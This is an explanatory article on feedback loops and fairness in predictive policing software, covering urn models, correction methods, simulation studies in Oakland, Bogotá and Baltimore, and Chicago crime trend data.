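The urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first new ball is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the next one is red with probability 2/3. After two new balls, the urn therefore holds three red and one black, two of each, or one red and three black, each with probability 1/3. Every possible split remains equally likely as more balls are added. In the long run, A's share of patrols settles, but it is as likely to settle near 5% as near 50%.

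A larger starting set narrows the range. With $n_A$ red and $n_B$ black balls at the start, the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are

$$m = \frac{n_A}{n_A + n_B}, \qquad \text{s.d.} = \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n_A + n_B + 1}}$$

With 10 records from each area at the start, the standard deviation of A's long-run share of the records is 11 percentage points. With 500 from each it is 1.6 points, so a fair start with plenty of data mostly stays fair. But if the officer starts with 600 records from A and 400 from B, A's share mostly stays at about 60% however many offences the officer finds afterwards, so the officer never learns that the areas are alike.

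In this urn, chance shifts the patrols, but nothing then enlarges the shift. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study a system where small shifts can grow, a service that retrains on its users' data and loses users when it makes errors. In their example, two groups start with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy. Random differences in accuracy lead one group to lose slightly more users, the next model fits the other group better, and after 500 rounds the first group has almost no users left. They prove that a perfectly fair starting point can be unstable, so that a small difference between the groups grows over time. Their result is about people who quit a service, but victims who stop calling the police after a poor response would drop out of the data in much the same way.

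### When one area has slightly more crime

Now let the crime rates differ, and let $x$ be the share of red balls, which is also A's share of patrols. The ratio of new records from A to new records from B is, on average,

$$\frac{x}{1-x} \cdot \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_B}$$

The model should learn the second fraction, which is the ratio of crime. The first fraction is the ratio of patrols and should not affect what the model learns.

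Suppose a patrol finds an offence on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A should get 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6%. If A starts with 50% of the patrols, 47.6% of new records come from A, and its share of patrols begins to drift towards the correct level. Once it reaches that level, however, only 45.2% of new records come from A, so its share keeps falling. The drift continues because A's share of new records is smaller than its share of patrols, however small that share becomes.

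To find where this ends, we need the average daily change in $x$. Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, works it out for any urn with two colours. Suppose that a visit to A adds $a$ red and $b$ black balls, and a visit to B adds $c$ red and $d$ black. These numbers can be averages, such as 0.1 balls for an area where one visit in ten produces a record. If the urn holds $T$ balls, a visit to A changes the red share by

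$$\frac{xT + a}{T + a + b} - x = \frac{a - (a+b)x}{T + a + b}$$

The change after a visit to B has the same form, with $c$ in place of $a$ and $d$ in place of $b$. The officer visits A with probability $x$ and B with probability $1-x$. When $T$ is large, the average change is therefore about $f(x)/T$, where

$$f(x) = x\,[a - (a+b)x] + (1-x)\,[c - (c+d)x]$$

The share can settle only where $f(x) = 0$. If there are two such points, it settles at the one where $f$ slopes downwards, because there a small move in either direction brings a push back. With discovered incidents only, $a = \lambda_A$, $d = \lambda_B$ and $b = c = 0$, which gives

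$$f(x) = (\lambda_A - \lambda_B)\,x\,(1-x)$$

For rates of 10% and 11% this is $-0.01\,x(1-x)$, which is negative for every $x$ between 0 and 1. A's share therefore keeps falling towards zero, and in the long run B gets all the patrols because it has a tenth more crime.

This is the paper's best-known result, and it is easy to misread because the theorem describes the long run without giving a time scale. With 100 starting records from each area, one patrol a day and no random variation, A's share takes about nine years to fall from 50% to 47.6%, and almost 90 billion years to fall to 10%. If the rates are instead 10% and 30%, the fall to 10% takes 29 years at one patrol a day, or about 15 weeks at 100 patrols a day.

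Discarding old records also speeds up the shift in patrols. If balls vanish after a year on average, A's share falls to 10% in about 23 years instead of billions when the discovery rates are 10% and 11%. But the urn then holds only about 40 balls, so few that chance moves the patrols faster than the difference in crime does. Whether a real model will run away within its working life therefore depends on how much the discovery rates differ, how many patrols supply its data and how quickly it discards old data.

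### Adding reported incidents

Reports reach the police from both areas, whichever one the officer visits. Let $w_d$ be the weight of discovered incidents in the data and $w_r$ the weight of reported ones, with $w_d + w_r = 1$. Ensign and colleagues assume that both kinds of incident enter the data at the true crime rate. The average numbers of new balls are then as follows.

| | Red balls added (A) | Black balls added (B) |
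|---|---|---|
| Visit to A | $w_d\lambda_A + w_r\lambda_A$ | $w_r\lambda_B$ |
| Visit to B | $w_r\lambda_A$ | $w_d\lambda_B + w_r\lambda_B$ |

Putting these four entries into $f(x) = 0$ gives

$$w_d(\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\,x^2 - \big[w_d(\lambda_B - \lambda_A) + w_r(\lambda_A + \lambda_B)\big]\,x + w_r\lambda_A = 0$$

With equal weights and rates of 10% and 30%, this becomes $0.1x^2 - 0.3x + 0.05 = 0$. The only solution between 0 and 1 is $(3 - \sqrt{7})/2$, or 17.7%. Area A has 25% of the crime and should get 25% of the patrols, but it gets 17.7%, a police-to-crime ratio of 0.71.

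The error depends heavily on the weights. For the same two crime rates, A's share of patrols in the long run is:

| Weight of discovered incidents | A's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% |
| 0.1 | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 17.7% |
| 0.9 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 0% |

Including reported incidents also overturns both earlier results. If the areas have equal crime rates, the $x^2$ term disappears and the only solution is $x = 1/2$, so any steady flow of accurate reports eventually returns the patrols to an even split, whatever the starting data. With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, area A gets 46.4% of the patrols, close to the correct 47.6%.

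Ensign and colleagues are less reassured, because the error is small only when the model largely ignores discovered incidents or when the areas have similar crime rates, and a force whose areas are similar has little need for predictions. The objection is fair, but the first condition is common for some offences. Wu and Frias-Martinez cite research in which victims or witnesses were the source of about 80% of reported crimes and police on the scene about 6%. A burglary model probably belongs near the top of the table and a drug model near the bottom.

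### Correcting the records

The loop arises because the number of discovered incidents depends on both crime and patrols. Ensign and colleagues remove the effect of patrols by discarding some records. When the officer finds an offence, the software draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two balls differ in colour. A discovery in A is therefore kept with probability $1-x$, and one in B with probability $x$.

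Suppose that A has a crime rate of 10% and B a rate of 30%, but the officer spends 900 days out of 1,000 in A. The officer finds about 90 offences in A and 30 in B, so the records show three times as much crime in A when it really has a third as much. The correction keeps 10% of the finds in A, which is 9, and 90% of those in B, which is 27. The ratio is now 1 to 3, as it should be. In general, the chances of adding a red and a black ball are

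$$x\,\lambda_A\,(1-x) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ is the same in both, so only the crime rates affect the balance.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, from survey statistics, is a less wasteful version of this idea. It keeps every record and divides each count by the probability of observation, which gives 90 / 0.9 = 100 for A and 30 / 0.1 = 300 for B. Both versions adjust the data going into a model, so a police force could use them with software whose inner workings it cannot see.

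If the data include reports, the force should filter only the discovered incidents, because the reports do not depend on where the officer went. The paper also describes giving full weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit. Either remedy is enough alone, but the paper's wording combines them, which would overcorrect. With rates of 10% and 30% and equal weights, area A would get about 30% of the patrols instead of 25%.

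The correction requires a database that shows which incidents officers discovered, and the force must know how likely it was to patrol each area. That likelihood must be above zero, because no weighting can recover offences from an area that officers never patrolled. A force that patrols only the highest-scoring boxes, as in PredPol's Los Angeles trial, would therefore have to send some patrols elsewhere at random.

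Measuring finds per visit instead of total finds does not guarantee an unbiased model either, particularly when officers choose whom to search. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a model that uses past searches to learn whom to search. If officers are prejudiced against Black people, they search them on weaker grounds, and more of those searches find nothing. The model learns that searches of Black people seldom succeed, so the more prejudiced the officers were, the fewer Black people it selects. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise finds that feedback loops can reduce a bias as well as reinforce it. An audit therefore has to measure the direction of a disparity rather than infer it from the existence of a loop.

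### More officers and more districts

The urn model has one officer and two areas, but a city has many of both. In a second paper, *Decision making with limited feedback* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues consider any number of officers and regions, and let crime vary freely from day to day. In their model, each officer can catch one offence, and the force sees only the offences it catches.

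In one of the paper's examples, three regions have 2, 1 and 4 offences, and a force sends them 1, 3 and 0 officers. The officers catch two offences and miss five. Four officers would have missed three in any case, so the poor deployment caused the other two misses. The number of officers with nothing to do is also two. A force cannot count the offences it misses, but it can count idle officers, and the paper proves that learning from one count is as good as learning from the other.

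With this method, the average daily loss compared with the best fixed deployment shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of days. A larger city can therefore avoid the loop, but the guarantee concerns catching offences and includes no fairness condition. The guarantee is also weak when crime moves, because the best fixed deployment may then perform poorly.

*Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* defines fairness as an equal chance of being caught in every district. This differs from Ensign and colleagues' goal of allocating officers in proportion to crime. Suppose one district has two offences every day, another has four every second day, and each officer can catch one offender a day. The districts have equal amounts of crime overall, so a proportional split of six officers sends three to each. They catch everyone in the first district but only 75%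 of offenders in the second. Sending two officers to the first and four to the second would catch everyone in both.

The paper proves that learning such a deployment can require a very large number of officers. If all the officers in a district are busy, the force knows only that there were at least as many offences as officers. Without some assumption about how crime counts vary, an algorithm can guarantee near-equal chances only if it at some point sends each district enough officers to reach half its residents.

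The problem disappears if daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events occurring at a constant average rate. A single number then determines the whole distribution, so the algorithm can infer how many offences patrols miss from the number they catch. It converges on a fair deployment as long as it never leaves a district without officers. The runaway result therefore still holds in larger cities for models that treat raw counts as the true level of crime, but not for every model that learns from its own patrols.

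### When crime rates change

Crime rates are fixed in the urn model. But if crime in A later overtakes crime in B, $f(x)$ changes sign and patrols start to return to A, provided it still gets some. Disparities can therefore shrink as well as grow. Semsar and colleagues saw amplification subside and then intensify in simulations with real crime data.

Changes in crime also create a problem that correcting the records cannot solve. *Predictive Enforcement* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024) models a police planner who makes no statistical errors and knows that an area without patrols produces no data. In the model, area A switches unpredictably between a safe state and a high-crime state, while area B has a known, constant crime rate.

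Suppose crime in A is high 40% of the time, and moving patrols there from B is worthwhile only when the probability of high crime in A is above 50%. When officers find an offence in A, the planner knows that crime there is high and keeps patrols in place. Each quiet day then lowers the planner's estimate of that probability, and once it falls below 50% the patrols leave. Without patrols, the planner learns nothing about A, so the estimate drifts to 40% and stays there. A never gets another patrol, even though crime there will still be high 40% of the time.

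B ends up with too many patrols even though the planner interprets every record correctly. The planner's mistake is choosing each day's patrols only for what they will achieve that day. At intermediate crime rates, a planner who also valued the information patrols provide would keep some in A.

A later version, *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2026), proves that if patrols are the only source of information, short-sighted use of data does no better in the long run than ignoring the data. Victims' reports can change this, because a report from A can bring the patrols back. Reports are therefore valuable in a changing city too, as they are in the urn model.

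### When patrols prevent crime

In the urn model, officers find offences but do not prevent them. Goodson and Hoyer-Leitzel (2021) point out in *Examining the Modeling Framework of Crime Hotspot Models in Predictive Policing* that research on predictive policing generally assumes instead that an officer's presence deters crime.

Deterrence can stop the runaway. Suppose again that the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B and that only discovered incidents are counted, but that a full-time patrol halves crime in an area and a part-time patrol reduces it proportionally less. A's share of patrols then settles at 43% instead of zero, because at that point both areas have a crime rate of 7.9%. If patrols moved further towards B, crime there would fall below the rate in A and they would drift back. A's share falls to zero only if a full-time patrol cuts crime by less than about 9%, since B then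 has more crime than A even when it has all the patrols.

Deterrence also makes the result harder to judge. B has half the crime and 57% of the patrols, so its police-to-crime ratio is 1.14, and an auditor would report that B has too many police. Without those patrols, however, B would have more crime than A. To decide B's fair share, the auditor would need to know how much crime there would be without patrols, which is even harder to observe than true crime.

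### When reports do not match true crime

Ensign and colleagues call the assumption that incident data track true crime one of their most crucial, and warn that their solution might not work without it. Suppose districts A and B again have equal crime, but police now receive reports of 40% of offences in A and 60% in B. An urn updated only with reports has no feedback loop, but it sends 40% of patrols to A instead of the correct 50%. If the urn also counts discovered incidents, which arrive at the true rate and have the same weight as reports, A still gets 40%. Filtering the discovered incidents raises this only to 43%, because the filter does not correct the skewed reports.

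The filter also works only if patrols don't affect how many offences residents report. If residents report more when there is an officer nearby to tell, extra patrols in B will produce extra reports there. Those reports are part of the feedback loop, but the correction leaves them in because the database lists them as reported incidents.

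## Simulations of policing models over time

Researchers use computer simulations to study a forecasting model across a whole city, rather than the two areas of an urn model. They generate crimes or take them from police files, assign patrols using the model's forecasts, apply a rule for which crimes enter the data, and repeat this for hundreds of simulated days. Because they know about every simulated crime, including those the simulated police miss, they can compare where patrols go with where crimes occur.

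### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known early study concerns drug crime in Oakland, California. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated drug use without police data by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-made list of residents that matches the city's census figures. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly over Oakland, but in police records from 2010, two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

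Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police files for every day of 2011 and counted how often it selected each square of the map. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

The study then added a feedback loop by raising the number of recorded drug crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and feeding the extra records back into it. The forecasts for selected squares increasingly exceeded those for other squares. The 20% is an assumption, and it also limits the loop's effect. In a square that the algorithm selects every day, records end up about 20% too high and then stop growing. The study therefore shows a skew getting worse, but not the runaway feedback of the urn model.

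The Markup (2021), an American news site that investigates technology, notes that the study did not use any of PredPol's actual predictions. PredPol says that it does not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that drug crime was the useful case because health surveys measure it independently of the police. Lum wrote that the argument applies to any records that cover some neighbourhoods better than others.

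Critics also objected that the health survey places drug users at home, although people use drugs elsewhere too. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the police incidents were for possession rather than dealing. The research Lum cites counts parties and nightclubs as indoor settings, which weakens this reply. But a 200-fold difference is far too large to be explained by drug use at parties and nightclubs.

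### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

A better defence from PredPol's developers was that their product learns from crimes that victims report, so patrols have little influence on the data. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested whether that is enough to prevent bias. Their simulation of Bogotá uses only victims' reports as data, and patrols affect neither crime nor the data.

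Akpinar and colleagues started from a survey by the city's chamber of commerce, which asked about 10,000 people in 19 districts about the first half of 2014. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of a crime, and 13% to 33% of those victims had told the police. The researchers generated six years of crimes to match the survey, using an aftershock process like PredPol's, and then deleted the crimes that victims did not report. They trained one model on all crimes and another on reported crimes only. On each of 189 days, each model picked the 50 squares with the highest forecasts from a grid of one-kilometre-wide squares. The researchers repeated the procedure 50 times.

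The model trained on all crimes gave each district about the right number of hot spots, but the model trained on reported crimes gave some districts too few and others too many. Usaquén, which had the city's highest share of victims and its lowest reporting rate, received only 20.4% of the hot spots that its true level of crime justified. Kennedy, where victims report more, received 126.1%, or 3.3 too many on an average day.

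Akpinar and colleagues also calculated how much true crime a square needed for the model to select it. The figures below are expected crimes per day in a city scaled down to a fortieth of its population.

| District | Victims who report | True crime needed for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 13% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 28% | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | 0.32 |

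A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe thus needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy.

The disparity did not follow class lines. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, while Kennedy is working and lower class. An audit that compared only rich districts with poor ones could have missed that the model predicted only a fifth of Usaquén's hot spots.

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct the forecasts by dividing each one by its district's reporting rate. Most districts then got roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. In Usaquén, the correction multiplies every forecast by 7.7, so if one square happens to have one more report than its neighbour, that counts as nearly eight more crimes. A proper correction would need a reporting rate for each square, which would require a separate survey in hundreds of small areas.

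Even the district rates are uncertain. If the survey's respondents were spread evenly, each district had about 526. In Suba, where 5% had been victims, that would mean about 26 victims, and the 19% reporting rate would be based on about five people who went to the police. The survey also records where victims live, which may not be where the crime took place.

The simulation keeps reporting rates fixed, so it compares districts with one another but does not track any district through a change in recording practices. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* demonstrates its method for handling crimes missing from the data on a similar simulation.

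Recording can also change when officers downgrade or upgrade offences. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which P. Jeffrey Brantingham, one of PredPol's developers, simulated this by removing or adding between 2% and 20% of the crimes in a real dataset. Added crimes shifted the model's parameters by more than one standard deviation once they reached 10%, while removals had to be larger to do so. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold, since a few extra reports can move a PredPol patrol to another block.

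### Putting patrols back into the simulation

*FairSense* uses simulated Bogotá crimes of the same kind and adds the feedback loop that Akpinar and colleagues left out. The model again picks 50 hot spots a day, but the chance that a crime enters the data now depends on where the police are. Nobody knows the real chances, so the researchers tried five values between 80% and 100% for crimes near a hot spot and seven between 20% and 50% for crimes elsewhere. They also tried three values for the distance over which a hot spot has an effect, which made 105 combinations. They simulated each combination repeatedly until its average settled, for a total of 2,304 runs.

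The unfairness score, the typical percentage difference between two districts, rose from an average of 0.7% at the start to 21.5% by the last step. Nearly all of these simulated cities would have passed a fairness check on the first day.

The researchers then used a regression to find out which of the three conditions mattered most. The discovery rate away from hot spots, in places without patrols, explained 69% of the variation in how far unfairness rose, while the rate near hot spots explained only about 5%. Part of this difference comes from the design, because the first rate varied over 30 percentage points and the second over 20. But the rate away from hot spots still has the larger effect when both change by the same amount. Based on the regression coefficients, raising it by ten points lowers the peak rise in unfairness by about 3.5 points, while raising the rate near hot spots by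 ten points increases the peak rise by about 1.3 points.

That agrees with the urn model, where reports from the unpatrolled area bring patrols back to it. Auditors can also watch for residents outside the hot spots no longer reporting crimes, because the feedback loop then gets stronger even if the software hasn't changed.

### Data or model

Researchers disagree about whether biased data or the model itself produces these disparities. Akpinar and colleagues blame the data, because a simple moving average of each square's past crimes misplaced hot spots in much the same way as the aftershock model. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* that a model can create a biased loop even from unbiased data. They gave an aftershock model random crimes on a grid of 1,600 squares, and hot spots still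 formed.

Semsar and colleagues are not convinced that the model caused the hot spots. The simulated police could patrol only ten areas, so they had to pick ten even if all were equally dangerous, and the hot spots may come from this shortage of police. The Bogotá comparison is also limited because both of its models forecast from a weighted average of recent nearby crimes, so their agreement is little evidence about models that work differently.

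The two results are compatible. When crimes are random, chance decides which squares become hot spots, as in an urn model with equal crime rates. Over many runs, no district would come out worse than another, but a real city goes through the process only once.

### Three ways of forecasting crime in Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues used real police records of crimes to simulate 300 days of policing in Baltimore from 1 January 2019. They compared PredPol with two kernel density maps. One map used only the last month of crime data, and they consider it the closest to ordinary hot-spot policing. The other, like PredPol, used a year of data.

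On each simulated day, the model distributes the officers among neighbourhoods. One officer has a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the neighbourhood, two officers have a 75% chance, and three have an 87.5% chance. The next day's forecast uses the detected crimes and, in some settings, reported ones. The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the reporting rate (0% or 40%) and the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and ran each model 20 times in each of the eight resulting settings.

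Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol did best. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, about 13 percentage points more than the one-month map but only 1.3 points more than the one-year map. It also had the smallest gap in police-to-crime ratio between Black and White neighbourhoods in six settings, and the most even distribution among individual neighbourhoods in six. The one-month map had the least even distribution in all eight. This is a reason to doubt that replacing PredPol with an analyst's hot-spot map would make a force fairer.

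The trend was less favourable to PredPol. The table shows in how many of the eight settings each disparity grew over the 300 days.

| Disparity | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-to-crime ratio, between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Police-to-crime ratio, Black and White neighbourhoods | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Average police share, Black and White neighbourhoods | 4 | 2 | 2 |

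PredPol's disparities also changed faster than those of the maps on most measures. PredPol detected the most crimes in four settings on the first day, but the one-year map led in six on the last day. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol could become less fair and less accurate than hot-spot maps if it ran for longer. A city that chose its software based on first-day results, or even first-year averages, might therefore choose differently a few years later.

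The speed at which the racial gaps change is less certain. When the researchers repeated the runs with reporting rates of 20% and 60%, the one-month map changed fastest on two of the four measures and PredPol on the other two. They report that their results on the speed of racial bias do not hold across reporting rates. They measure speed by the steepness of a trend line, whether it rises or falls, so a racial gap that closes quickly also counts as fast. The one-year map changes slowly because one more day makes little difference to a year of records, and this result is more reliable, at least for differences between neighbourhoods.

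The simulated PredPol also may not behave like the real product. In the simulation, each neighbourhood's chance of getting officers is proportional to its forecast, whereas police in the Los Angeles trial patrolled only the top-scoring boxes. The simulation spreads officers more widely, which probably makes PredPol look more even than the software that police used.

### Which group gets more police

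In most runs, Black neighbourhoods received more policing on average. Over the 300 days, PredPol's patrols usually shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it was trained on aggravated assaults, but towards White ones when it was trained on all crimes. When it was trained on assaults, all of the ten neighbourhoods it most often over-policed were Black except Downtown. Most of the ten were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton, when it was trained on all crimes.

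This is partly explained by where the crimes occur. White neighbourhoods make up a much larger share of the highest-crime neighbourhoods when all crimes are counted than when only assaults are. A police force that adds theft to a model built for assaults could therefore reverse the model's racial disparity without changing any code, which is a good reason to repeat an audit whenever the target crimes change.

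Accuracy was no guide to racial fairness either, as its correlation with the racial gap in police share was only −0.13 across all settings. More accurate runs did have more even policing between neighbourhoods (a correlation of −0.98 between accuracy and inequality), but much of that relationship comes from the number of officers. With 400 officers instead of 40, police both reach more neighbourhoods and detect more crimes. Among runs with the same model, crimes and number of officers, the correlation between accuracy and inequality averaged −0.61 and varied widely.

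### When a shrinking gap is on its way to the opposite disparity

The racial gap shrank in some of the Baltimore settings. Semsar and colleagues warn that this may not be an improvement, because they measure only the size of the gap and don't record which group has more police.

Suppose the police-to-crime ratio is 0.30 higher in Black neighbourhoods than in White ones at launch, and the difference falls by 0.002 every day.

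| Day | Black minus White | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| 200 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 300 | −0.30 | 0.30 |

The middle column shows that patrols moved steadily from one group to the other and passed parity on day 150. An auditor who looked only at the last column would see a large improvement, then no change, then a relapse. An auditor who visited only on day 0 and day 300 would report that nothing had changed.

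Semsar and colleagues found that whenever the racial gap shrank, patrols were shifting towards the group that had received less attention at the start. They expect that with more time, these runs would pass parity and develop a disparity in the other direction. The finding is true almost by definition, since a gap between two groups can only close if the group with less gains on the group with more, and it does not show whether the shift will stop at parity. In an urn model with equal crime rates and accurate reports, for example, patrols return to an even split and stay there.

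To distinguish a correction from a reversal, an auditor has to record whether the gap is positive or negative and keep measuring after it closes. With only two audits, a fall from +0.30 to +0.10 could be either a correction or the first half of a reversal.

A third possibility is that the disparity swings back and forth. Semsar and colleagues used real crimes in their simulation, and a new cluster of reported crimes can draw officers away from the old hot spots. The disparity then shrinks before growing again around the new ones. The researchers suggest that weather and other seasonal factors could make this happen every year. Their simulation ends in late October, before a full year has passed, so it cannot distinguish a seasonal swing from a lasting trend. They chose not to run it longer because crime would have changed too much for them to isolate the effect of the feedback loop.

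### Ratios from 0.08 to 15,714

Barman and Barman also simulated Baltimore for 2017 to 2019, and added Chicago for 2022. They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The first generates patrol locations and the second is trained to distinguish them from the locations of real crimes, so the first gradually learns to imitate the crime map. The first network places 60 officers each month, and an officer within 700 feet of a crime has an 85% chance of detecting it.

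They then divided the detection rate for Black residents by the rate for White residents for each month and averaged the monthly ratios over the year. The results below are for simulations in which officers' own detections are the only source of data.

| City and year | Mean ratio | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore 2017 | 0.95 | −3.1 points |
| Baltimore 2018 | 0.08 | −14.2 points |
| Baltimore 2019 | 15,714 | +1.6 points |
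| Chicago 2022 | 0.22 | −7.3 points |

By the ratio, 2019 was by far the most extreme year. By the difference, 2018 was about nine times worse.

The monthly ratio was above 999 from May to December 2019. That would happen if the simulated officers detected no crimes for White residents in those months and the software replaced the zero with a tiny constant. If the constant were one millionth, a detection rate of 1.57% for Black residents would give a ratio of 15,700.

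Barman and Barman's own sensitivity test contradicts their claim that the figure is not a result of an unstable model. For the same city, year and mode, with the same 60 officers and 700-foot radius, the test gives a ratio of 0.08. Officers would then be detecting crimes for Black residents at about a twelfth of the White rate, instead of thousands of times more often. Halving the number of officers moves the ratio to 7.7. The reported number of runs also doesn't match the study's design. Three years in Baltimore and one in Chicago, each with two modes and 11 months, make 88 runs, but Barman and Barman report 264. They may have counted each of their three racial groups separately, which would exactly triple the total.

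The simulation also has no feedback loop. Each month's network learns from that month's police records, not from earlier simulated detections, so the simulation cannot support Barman and Barman's claim of runaway feedback. They also conclude that residents' reports dampen the disparity, because the yearly ratios stayed between 0.61 and 1.22 when the data came from reports. But they assumed that every crime has the same 52.1% chance of being reported, which largely builds in this relative stability. In Bogotá, where reporting rates differed, reports caused the disparity.

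In one of their experiments, they replaced 30% of the training crimes with artificial ones, balanced by race, to reduce the bias. The difference in detection rates went from −3.3 points to +3.3 points, crossing parity without changing in size. It is hard to know what the balancing did, because retraining the network alone might have moved the result by as much.

Barman and Barman recommend a new audit every year because the ratios varied so much between years. The advice is sensible, but their study only weakly supports it. They would have had to train the network several times on the same month of records to separate a change in the city from randomness in the network. Auditors of any model that involves chance need to do the same, or they may mistake random variation for a new disparity.

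### What the simulations assume

Each simulation needs a rule for what counts as true crime and for how a crime enters the data. The rules differ considerably.

| Simulation | True crime | How crimes enter the data |
|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac | Estimate from a health survey | Police records, plus 20% in selected squares |
| Akpinar and colleagues | Generated from a victim survey | 13% to 33% reported, depending on the district |
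| *FairSense* | Generated in a similar way | 80% to 100% near hot spots, 20% to 50% elsewhere |
| Semsar and colleagues | Police records | 50% chance per officer, and 0 or 40% reported |
| Barman and Barman | Police records | 85% chance per nearby officer, or 52.1% reported |

The two Baltimore studies treat police records as a complete list of crimes, so their simulations leave out unreported burglaries. Semsar and colleagues also apply the same 40% reporting rate everywhere, which leaves out the differences in reporting between areas that moved the hot spots in Bogotá. They acknowledge both limits.

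The detection rates in these simulations are largely guesses. Semsar and colleagues chose 50% as a neutral value because they had no reliable estimate. Barman and Barman's 85% has no better basis. They also credit their reporting rate to a Pew Research Center publication whose title is about public knowledge of political parties. None of these detection rules accounts for the possibility that real officers may look harder for crime in places the software has marked as dangerous.

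The choice of model and measure can reverse a simulation's conclusion. Two studies simulated policing in Baltimore in 2019 using the city's public crime data. In one, PredPol's patrols moved towards White neighbourhoods when the model was trained on all crimes. The other mainly found far more detection for Black residents. The studies used different models and measures, so neither refutes the other, but a city council that had commissioned only one could have prepared for the wrong disparity.

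Patrols do not prevent any crimes in the five simulations. Akpinar and colleagues point out that this matters because, if patrols work, reports from the area fall, and the model may then send officers away from where they were doing the most good.

Researchers can build these effects into a simulation. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of crime policy in Bolivia, makes the chance of a report depend on trust in institutions and counts crimes and reports separately. Its hot-spot patrols reduce crime in the areas they cover, but some of it reappears elsewhere. The researchers had to set the strength of each effect, and another team could justify different values.

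Semsar and colleagues suggest a use for such uncertain forecasts. A city would simulate its system before launch, record the expected trend and compare it with the observed trend at every audit. A mismatch would mean that at least one assumption was wrong, but the city would not know from this alone whether the error concerned crime, reporting or patrols.

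## Evidence that offending, reporting and recording change unevenly

The simulations had to assume how crime moves and how much of it is reported to the police. Researchers have measured parts of this in real places, but only with incomplete data. Police records cover every street but do not separate offending from reporting. Victim surveys do, but only for large areas. Inspectors can check whether officers record what victims tell them, but these checks miss victims who never call the police.

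### Hot spots that last while their crimes change

*Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis*, a study of Chicago's crime reports from 2001 to 2022, cites earlier research in which about 5% of block-long street segments remained crime hot spots for more than a decade. If serious crime tends to stay on the same streets, an auditor who sees a forecast map change abruptly has reason to check whether the records or the software have changed.

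The amount and kind of crime inside a hot spot are less stable. The Chicago study identifies eight hot spots. Theft made up 80% of recorded crime in the one around the Loop, the main business district, but 36% in another. The standard deviation of the yearly totals was 17% of the average in the steadiest hot spot and 33% in the least steady. The study draws its hot spots once, from all 22 years together, so it can show crime changing inside fixed areas but not whether a hot spot moved or disappeared.

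Across the city, recorded burglaries fell by 71% over the period and robberies by 51%, while homicides ended slightly higher than they began. If a model had been trained on all the serious offences in the data, burglaries would have made up 13% of its examples in 2001 and 7% in 2022, even though its intended target had not changed. In the Baltimore simulations, changing the mix of crimes was enough to shift patrols towards a different racial group's neighbourhoods.

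### The 2020 pandemic

When lockdowns began in 2020, Chicago's recorded crimes moved in different directions.

| Offence | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 61,680 | 40,223 | 39,258 | 53,152 |
| Burglary | 9,635 | 8,704 | 6,605 | 7,532 |
| Robbery | 7,990 | 7,848 | 7,899 | 8,959 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 8,963 | 9,893 | 10,487 | 21,295 |
| Homicide | 508 | 796 | 809 | 713 |

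These are police figures, so some of the movement could come from changes in reporting, but for car theft we can put a limit on how much. *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023* (Wang and Thompson, 2025) found that city residents reported about 73% of car thefts to the police in those years. If Chicago was typical and that share had risen to 100%, recorded thefts would have grown by 38%. They grew by 103% in 2022 alone, so most of the increase must have come from more thefts. Changes in reporting could explain even less of the movement in homicide, because the police learn of nearly every case.

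The 35% drop in recorded ordinary theft in 2020 does not by itself show that fewer thefts took place. City residents report only about 20% of these thefts, and a fall in that share to 13% would have produced the whole drop even if the number of thefts had stayed the same. A real fall in theft is still the more likely explanation, because lockdown had closed the shops and kept the crowds away.

Even a well-made chart of crime shares is easy to misread, because a fall in one type of crime raises the shares of the others. In the Loop, theft's share of recorded crime dropped sharply in 2020 and burglary's share jumped. The Chicago study attributes the jump to break-ins at empty commercial buildings. That may be right, but with the Loop's usual mix of crime, halving theft and changing nothing else would raise burglary's share from 3.4% to 5.6%.

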